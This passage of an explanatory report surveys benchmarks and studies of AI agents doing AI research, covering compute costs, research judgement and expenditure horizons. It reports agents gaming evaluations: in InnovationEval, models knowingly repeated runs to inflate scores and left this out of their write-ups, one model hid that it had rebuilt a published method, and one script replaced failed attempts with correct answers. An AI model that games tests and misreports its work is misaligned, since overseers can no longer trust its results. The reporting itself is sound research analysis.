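
Monitoring can still save a lot of compute. If a run on 1,000 chips crashes at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until 8 a.m., the laboratory loses 6,000 chip-hours, worth $15,000 at $2.50 an hour. An agent that restarts the run within minutes saves nearly all of that time. Most agent work uses chips that could otherwise run experiments, but a monitoring agent may save more compute than it uses.

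### Speeding up a program

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, measures the time and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

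This comparison does not show that Claude is 13 times as good as an engineer at optimisation in general, because the human figure is for at most one working day. A person with a week might get much further. The code must also have been quite inefficient to begin with if a person could make it four times as fast in a day. A laboratory's main training programs, which engineers have spent years improving, probably offer much smaller gains.

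Earlier agents were good at short tasks with a numerical score. METR compared agents running on two 2024 models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, all the agents outperformed the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time.

Faster programs matter for the division of compute because they let the laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. The amount of compute freed depends more on which program the agent works on than on the size of the speedup. If one program uses 10 percent of the experimental compute and an agent makes it 52 times as fast, almost all of that 10 percent becomes available for other experiments. Doubling the speed of a program that uses half the experimental compute would free 25 percent of the total.

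The agent can also exploit gaps in the correctness checks. If the checks cover only small inputs, for example, a faster version of the program may pass them all and still fail on large ones. Before the agent starts work, the researcher has to decide which properties the program must keep, and a mistake in that decision may go unnoticed until much later.

### Reproducing a paper

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce published research. The model receives a paper's code and data, and has to rerun the code and confirm that the results match. This can mean installing old software, finding the right command or repairing a program that no longer works. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

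Anthropic calls the ability to reproduce published results a prerequisite for original research, but CORE-Bench tests only part of what a laboratory needs from a replication. An agent can reproduce a paper's numbers exactly even if the original experiment was badly designed, because the same flawed code gives the same flawed result. A laboratory also wants to know whether the paper's idea works on the larger models that the laboratory itself uses. That requires new experiments, which may use a lot of compute, and there is no published answer to compare them with.

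### Why checkable tasks came first

Agents do best on tasks that have a clear goal and a quick automatic check, and where each attempt uses little compute. In Anthropic's speedup test, for example, the goal is to make a training program run faster, and success is measured with a clock and a set of tests. Each attempt uses little compute because the program trains only a small model. Much debugging is similar, because the engineer wants the crash to stop and can soon see whether it has.

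An unreliable agent is still useful if its work can be checked quickly. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in four, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 percent. An automatic test can pick out the successful attempt. Without one, a researcher would have to examine all eight, which could take longer than doing the task by hand. The benefit is usually smaller in practice, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. METR took this approach in its early evaluation, scoring agents on the best result from several runs.

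The cost of an attempt determines how often a laboratory can afford to repeat it. Eight attempts that each use one chip for six minutes take less than one chip-hour in total. If each attempt needs 1,000 chips for a day, eight of them take 192,000 chip-hours, which cost $480,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. At that price, the laboratory needs to choose a good experiment the first time.

Automatic checks also help laboratories train their models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones, and tests provide it easily. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kinds of task that laboratories find easiest to delegate.

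Benchmarks favour these tasks too, since a benchmark needs a way to mark the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should manage according to their benchmark scores with the length they manage inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of success, because an agent that needs one small correction can't count as finishing without help. But a factor of 33 is large, and real research involves unclear requests and systems that nobody has fully documented.

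Outside assessments have the same problem. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence about Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. The clear tasks are also becoming less useful for comparing models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

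Agents succeed at checkable tasks, but not yet at the whole of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

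## Choosing problems and judging results

A laboratory can rerun a programming task that needs little compute until an agent gets it right, but a badly chosen experiment uses chips that a better one needed. Poor judgement does more harm when the laboratory can test only a small share of its ideas. If it has enough chips to test every idea, it will find the good ones however badly it ranks them, but if it can test only one in a hundred, finding them depends almost entirely on the ranking.

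Suppose the values of the available ideas follow a bell curve, as do the laboratory's estimates of them. Let ρ be the correlation between estimated and true value, which is 0 for a laboratory that picks at random and 1 for one with perfect judgement. If the laboratory tests the ideas it ranks highest, a standard result from statistics is that their average value is ρ × i standard deviations above that of a typical idea, where i depends only on the share of ideas the laboratory can test. The table gives this average.

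| Share of ideas tested | i | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best half | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.13 |

If agents come up with ten times as many ideas while the number of experiments stays the same, the share of ideas tested falls from a tenth to a hundredth. At ρ = 0.4, the average value of the tested ideas then rises from 0.70 to 1.07. Keeping the original ideas and doubling ρ to 0.8 would raise the average more, from 0.70 to 1.40. If the extra ideas are harder to judge and ρ drops to 0.2, the average falls to 0.53, which is lower than the laboratory achieved with fewer ideas.

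### Finding a better training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry a research project from the first idea to a working result. In the first version, which Owen described in October 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours to invent a post-training technique (a way to train a model further after its main training run). The technique had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

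Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

The task had a clear numerical score, like the programming tasks at which agents excel. But testing each idea required training runs, so an agent could not try thousands of variants and keep the best.

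Several newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, although the method works. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model fell short of the original result. A lack of ideas therefore explains only part of the gap, because these models also had trouble carrying out an idea and interpreting their results.

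SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success, which most human projects don't produce. A typical researcher with 3,000 chip-hours might fall short of it too. One paper is also a small sample, and the agents might have found another invention easier or harder to match.

### Giving up on ideas too early

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, further credits for chips and full access to the web. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would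 conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The agent's paper on it scored 2 out of 6, a rejection. The other question was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has changed in character, and the agent's paper on that scored 1, a strong rejection. Twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated beforehand the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30 percent.

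The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most coauthors had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses were also good, and the human authors recognised some of their own early ideas in them.

The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses. They used small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, took a failed test as proof that the idea was wrong, and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

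A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If a test detects a working idea only 30 percent of the time, an agent that starts with three working ideas has a 34 percent chance of discarding all of them (0.7³). A larger test would use more chips, but these agents had resources to spare, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or compute would have changed the outcome, though trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off did produce worse papers.

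An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents did not pick out the serious ones. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

To check whether the agent software was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. Sol found a better dataset, with real changes in the data, but its experiments were again too small. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money before it began to scale up a candidate solution.

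The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent could not just report that the project had failed. These are reasons to be careful with the exact scores, but they do not explain why agents with days left stopped looking for a better approach.

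Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's result in InnovationEval.

### Deciding which results to trust

A laboratory that believes a false result will use more compute following it up. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

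If run scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. An agent that reports this score has used ten runs' worth of compute to produce a misleading number, and somebody has to read the records closely to discover the error.

Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable behaviour in their main runs, where agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents were writing a paper.

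In a much larger experiment, agents judged each other's work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the experiment, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open language models. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

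The agents were good at checking numbers against the files behind them and at finding faults in code when they read it. One agent, the editor of a journal that the agents ran, looked at the programs behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Referees that read only the text did about as well as chance, with 17 correct verdicts out of 32. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the weakness, but the referees could not tell them from drafts that hid it.

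Reliable checking therefore needs its own experiments. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, less than four cents each. In a separate exercise, a guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Running only the major criticisms would have missed those 24, but running every criticism takes chips away from new research.

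Agents had more trouble interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that no effect existed, the same mistake the agents made in the shadow evaluations. Some agents also mistook faults in their equipment for discoveries, plotting thousands of errors caused by a request limit as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Choosing the question

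The agents in the shadow evaluations received a question that human researchers had already found worth months of work. Agents that choose their own questions tend to produce sound studies of limited interest. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five papers by such agents. Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each paper twice. Their average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for how widely the results applied.

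In 19 of the 20 reviews, the AI reviewer judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Such an experiment is a poor use of compute because a predictable answer provides less information. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information on average if both answers are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if the researcher is already 90 percent sure. The experiment uses the same amount of compute in both cases.

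METR's report by Kinniment and colleagues, published on November 20, 2026, included tests of judgement. In one, public models had to design new evaluations of AI, a task close to the daily work of METR's own researchers. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Despite these weaknesses in judgement, the report found that the length of task models can complete was still growing exponentially.

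The alphaXiv study compared its agents' work with human papers on one subject, continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted, 90 percent introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20 percent of the agents' 125 studies. In addition, 76 percent of the human papers offered a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11 percent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents instead diagnosed a problem in a test setting they had built themselves.

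This comparison favours the human researchers, because conferences select for new methods and the agents' studies went through no similar selection. A second comparison used 202 human preprints matched to agent studies, whether or not a conference had accepted them. Here the human papers led on novelty by only 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. But the judges were two Gemini models that read only the text, and the same study had found text-only AI judges unreliable. All 21 configurations it examined failed a simple test involving scrambled words. The true difference could therefore be smaller than 0.39 points or much larger.

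Maier also reports that when agents could see each other's scores, they crowded around an early leader and explored less. If a hundred agents all test variants of one idea, the laboratory uses a hundred agents' worth of compute but learns about only one part of the problem.

### Where agents chose well

Two results from Anthropic point the other way. In the first, from April 2026, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

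The project measured success by how much of a gap the agents could close. The floor was the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and the ceiling was that of the strong model after training on correct answers:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80, these results would correspond to accuracies of 64.6 percent for the humans and 79.4 percent for the agents.

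The two sides did not have equal budgets. Two people working 40 hours each would put in a tenth of the agents' hours, and their time would cost about $9,500 at the *TasteVal* rate of $119 an hour, not counting compute. Even so, a result four times better for perhaps twice the money is impressive, and the agents designed all the experiments themselves.

Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that a program can score. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents decided what to try, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, these agents always had a score to show whether an idea had worked.

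The result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases. Laboratories test ideas on small models because large runs are expensive, so a small experiment is useful only if it predicts the result at full scale. A researcher with good judgement would know which of the agents' methods to distrust before a large run, and the 97 percent figure does not measure that ability.

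Anthropic also tested smaller decisions. Its staff picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken an unhelpful detour, all from sessions between January and March 2026. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

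Anthropic points out that this test does not compare models and people fairly, because it includes only cases where the person's choice could have been improved. If a researcher goes wrong in one decision out of ten, the test covers only that one, so a model could do well on it and still choose worse than the researcher in many of the other nine.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, since all the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 examples, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. A Claude judge may also favour the kind of answer that newer Claude models give. The choices were about the next step in a session, often about why a run had crashed or a score was low, and were much narrower than choosing a research programme.

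### Can models learn research judgement?

Agents built on mid-2026 models were worse than good researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. People disagree about how long that will last.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse models being worse at a skill with models improving at it slowly. Tasks differ only in how hard their answers are to check, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. Models also apply some of what they learn from easy-to-check tasks to these harder ones. Todd puts the lag at a couple of years, though research taste might improve more slowly than most skills.

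The opposing argument starts from the cost of feedback. Reinforcement learning needs many judged attempts, and it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. Suppose a model needs 10,000 judged attempts to learn a skill. If each is a debugging task that uses a tenth of a chip-hour, the total is 1,000 chip-hours, or $2,500 at $2.50 an hour. If each is a research project the size of InnovationEval's, the total is 30 million chip-hours, or $75 million.

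A large laboratory could pay $75 million, which is less than 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI would spend on research compute in 2025. Finding the time may be harder. A project running on 64 chips takes about two days, so 100 successive rounds of training would take more than six months. The figure of 10,000 attempts is invented, and real training might need far more or far fewer. Projects at the scale of a laboratory's largest experiments would cost many times as much and would take chips away from the research they are supposed to improve.

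Laboratories might instead get enough feedback from records of past experiments, whose outcomes they already know. Anthropic turned 129 moments from such records into a test, and the same method could supply training examples. But a record shows only what happened after the choice a researcher made, so a judge has to guess how the alternatives would have turned out.

AI reviewers are another possible source. In the shadow evaluations, they recognised weaknesses that the agents could not fix, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The researchers could not establish whether their own reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The referees in the alphaXiv study rejected good and bad versions alike. A model trained against such referees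 might learn to word its papers more carefully without choosing better experiments.

Todd expects that a more efficient learning algorithm could shorten the wait, perhaps to as little as a year, and thinks that finding one is probably itself a task whose results are easy to check. InnovationEval comes close to testing that idea directly, since its agents had to find a better training method and were scored on the result. The agents' 15 percent suggests that a clear score is not enough when each attempt takes a lot of compute. But InnovationEval tested only two models on one problem, and Epoch AI says recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

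The two sides also disagree about how much judgement AI research needs. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal while people continue to set the direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended skills they measured may not be the ones that hold progress back. Anthropic accepts that more compute and data may not give models the judgement of a great researcher, and that this might need a new kind of model. It considers this unlikely, however.

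Repeating the tests on newer models would help settle how fast judgement is improving. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers, test Opus 5 and Fable 5, and do more runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also plans to expand InnovationEval, but it cannot reuse the same task, because SDPO is probably in the training data of newer models. Each new generation needs to be tested on a human discovery too recent for it to have been trained on.

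## When an agent costs less than a person for the same result

An agent that is cheap to run can still cost more than a person for the same result, because the laboratory also pays for its failed attempts, its experiments and the time people spend checking its work. A fair comparison includes all these costs for the agent, includes wages and experiments for the person, and measures how much improvement each achieved for the money spent.

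For a task that either succeeds or fails, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. Erol and colleagues proposed this measure in 2025, and METR (2026) includes it in a survey of ways to score agents. Suppose a debugging attempt costs $10 in model use and chips and succeeds one time in four. A correct fix then costs $40 on average. If an engineer paid $150 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, an attempt costs $47.50 and a correct fix costs $190. An engineer who could fix the bug alone in an hour would cost $150. If an automatic test replaced the engineer's checks, the agent's fix would cost about $40, just over a quarter of the engineer's cost.

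Most research results vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so a cost comparison has to hold quality fixed. In *TasteVal*, an expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports that the model matched the best human result with less than half the experimental resources. The agent therefore saved on both wages and experiments on these eight tasks, but the test covers only the choice of experiments, because the same AI coder carried out every proposal.

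### Short and long budgets

Whether an agent or a person is cheaper can also depend on how much the laboratory is willing to spend. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's early comparison of agents with 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours cover several separate attempts, so the result does not show what one person could do in four uninterrupted days.

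Hours are a poor measure of cost because an hour of an expert's time costs far more than an hour of running an agent. RE-Bench also compared scores by money spent, but left out the cost of the compute used for experiments.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that expresses all of these costs in dollars. One curve shows how much improvement a laboratory gets from a given sum spent on people, and another shows how much it gets from the same sum spent on an agent. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross, where an agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. Formally, if s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x and s_H(x) is the human's, the horizon is the largest x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x).

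In the following example, people improve a program by 0.4 percent for every $1,000 spent. The agent's improvement, in percent, is 1.5 × (1 − e^(−x)), where x is spending in thousands of dollars. It rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1.5 percent.

| Budget | Agent's improvement | People's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 0.95% | 0.40% |
| $2,000 | 1.30% | 0.80% |
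| $3,650 | 1.46% | 1.46% |
| $5,000 | 1.49% | 2.00% |
| $10,000 | 1.50% | 4.00% |

The expenditure horizon is $3,650, but a laboratory that can use both agents and people should stop running the agent at about $1,320, because after that another dollar brings more improvement from a person. By then the agent has achieved a 1.1 percent improvement, which would have cost $2,750 in human work. METR calls the $1,430 difference the cost saving and considers it somewhat closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, though harder to estimate.

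If the laboratory has $5,000 and human work still yields the same return after the agent has finished, it can spend $1,320 on the agent and the rest on people. That gives an improvement of nearly 2.6 percent, more than either would achieve alone.

### The NanoGPT test

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

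To estimate the human curve, METR asked two leading contributors how long they had worked on six of their records. They remembered spending about 140 hours for a combined improvement of 9.8 percent, or 14 hours per 1 percent. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. An AI model that read the code for the later records estimated 10 hours per 1 percent, which METR raised to about 16 because the model's estimates had been lower than the contributors' figures. METR valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1 percent.

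Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model use and chips over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found none when it repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which made training about 1.5 percent and 1 percent faster, respectively.

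The $3,300 horizon equals 22 hours of human work at METR's wage, while people had put an estimated 1,650 hours into the whole contest. The contest's maintainer would also have rejected some of the agents' changes, such as stopping a training run the moment its score reached the target. Only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes the maintainer would accept.

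The results depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1 percent improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that comparisons between models are more reliable than the dollar amounts. But GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest of the three prices and well behind at the other two.

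METR included the cost of experiments for agents but not for people. This makes little difference here, because each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. Across 25 records, that is roughly $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of work. In research that needs large training runs, leaving out people's experiments would greatly understate what people cost.

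Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. Each agent had constant access to 32 H100s and probably used them wastefully. METR still expects that a more economical setup would change the horizon only a little. Once an agent's improvement has levelled off at 1.3 percent, the curves cross near 1.3 × $2,500, or about $3,300, no matter how quickly the agent reached that level.

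The starting record already included some improvements by agents, which left fewer easy ones to find. If a company had trained its model on this contest, that would also have used up some of the gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test also excluded Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

The method measures agents working alone, although researchers usually work with them. A person who uses an agent well should do better than either alone, but METR has found cases in which people did worse with AI help. If agents ever beat people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross. For that case, METR suggests comparing how much agents and people cost to reach the same score. If an agent needs $500 to make an improvement that costs $2,500 in human work, it is five times as cheap, whether or not a horizon exists.

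### Why two agents may not match two people

If an agent with $3,300 does as well as a person with $3,300, a laboratory might expect two such agents to do as well as two people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why they might not. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks low apples quickly but cannot reach the high ones, while a person can reach all of them, more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is:

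$$\text{apples left} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples still on the tree. Agent spending appears only in the term for low apples.

Suppose the agent can reach half the apples, with r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 0.4 for each $1,000. With $6,100, an agent or a person working alone picks 46 percent of the apples. With $12,200, two agents pick 50 percent and two people pick 70 percent. The second agent adds only 4 percentage points because the first has already picked almost all the apples that agents can reach.

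As in the earlier example, the laboratory should start with the agent and then switch to people. Setting the last dollar's returns equal gives an equation for x_A, the amount to spend on the agent:

$$e^{r_A x_A} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \left(\frac{r_A}{r_H} - 1\right)$$

With these numbers the right-hand side is 3, so x_A is about $2,750. If we spend that on the agent and the remaining $9,450 on people, together they pick 74 percent of the apples, slightly more than two people would pick.

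Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. METR's best result on NanoGPT, 22 hours, is below both estimates. They also define a "low apple" as whatever an agent can find, so their model can't be used to predict which problems will suit agents.

Because agents' returns level off early, a laboratory may spend little on them and still benefit a lot. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, considers a company that keeps spending until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of value. For such a company, spending divided by total value equals the elasticity of returns, which is the percentage rise in value from spending 1 percent more. In the example with two curves, the laboratory spends $1,320 on work worth $2,750, a ratio of 0.48. The ratio is lower if returns level off more sharply.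 A laboratory's daily spending on agents, such as OpenAI's, is therefore a poor guide to what the agents contribute.

### A one-time gain from each new model

A more capable model raises λ and can reach more apples. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and people have already picked half the apples in the newly reachable part of the tree, the new model can add at most 5 percent of the original crop. It then stalls like the old one. People keep picking the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. If AI instead made every researcher twice as productive, progress would stay faster for as long as they used it.

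Overall progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often and people use AI in their own work. The one-time gains could also grow. In a version of the model where better algorithms make the next agent more capable, agents keep improving without human help if β × f(λ) is above 1. β is the extra reach gained per apple, and f(λ) is how densely apples grow at the agent's current height. Cunningham and Shetty assume progress depends only on thinking, so neither version includes a shortage of chips for experiments.

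A test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits the model well. Over about two days in March 2026, an agent tried some 700 changes to his small training program. The roughly 20 that worked improved it by about 11 percent. Renting one H100 for two days costs about $120. The NanoGPT agents spent far more and gained much less on a program that many people, and some agents, had already improved.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents stalled on another version of the speedrun. This version counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to the optimizer (the method that adjusts a model during training). Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. They beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. But they made no progress when they had to propose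 only new ideas, and they needed new human records to keep improving. Those records gave the agents more to build on, a possibility that the apple-picking model leaves out.

A later and larger experiment fits the model less well. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 chips (a newer version of the H100) and no internet access. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The table, based on data from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, shows how much of that gap four of the models closed.

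| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 got much further than older models, as the apple-picking model predicts. But all four models continued to make gains after their first ones. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day, using 192 chip-hours, and another 284 over the following week, using about 1,480 chip-hours. On average, each step saved after the first day took nearly eight times as much chip time as one saved during it.

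The best models retested ideas that had failed earlier, because a change that does nothing in one version of the program may help in another. However, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the agents were catching up with gains that people had already made. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the best one if it looked promising, so the figures leave out the cost of the other runs.

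METR reviewed Anthropic in November and saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The acceleration could still come from a series of one-time gains, because a company with a better model every few months could go from one gain to the next without a visible pause.

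### What agents buy with $10, $50 or $200

FrontierML, which Induction Labs published in October 2026, tests whether agents can turn money into better AI models. Its 21 tasks include language-model training, computer vision and games. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 481* that an agent gets a computer without AI chips for 12 hours, a few test examples and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 for compute and data. The agent chooses how to build and train the model, which then has to perform well on hidden test data.

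| Wallet | Human researcher | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 56.0 | 45.4 | 25.5 |
| $50 | – | 52.4 | – |
| $200 | 66.1 | 58.8 | 29.6 |

The $50 score comes from EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score among models whose weights are public.

In RE-Bench, agents led on small budgets but gained less than people from larger ones. In FrontierML, Opus 5.5 gains more than the human researcher from a larger budget, trailing by 10.6 points with $10 but by only 7.3 with $200. Its score rises about 3 points each time the budget doubles, with no sign of levelling off up to $200. Kimi gains only about 1 point per doubling, so stronger models seem to make better use of extra money. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and RE-Bench limited time rather than money, so better agents may explain only part of the difference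 between their results.

The budget excludes the researcher's wages, which could easily be the largest cost. Opus 5.5 with $200 scores slightly higher than the person with $10. At $150 an hour, the extra $190 would pay for little more than an hour of the researcher's time. If the person needs several hours per task, the agent is probably cheaper for a score of about 56. No agent reached a score of 66, so costs can't be compared at that level.

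### Rewriting large programs

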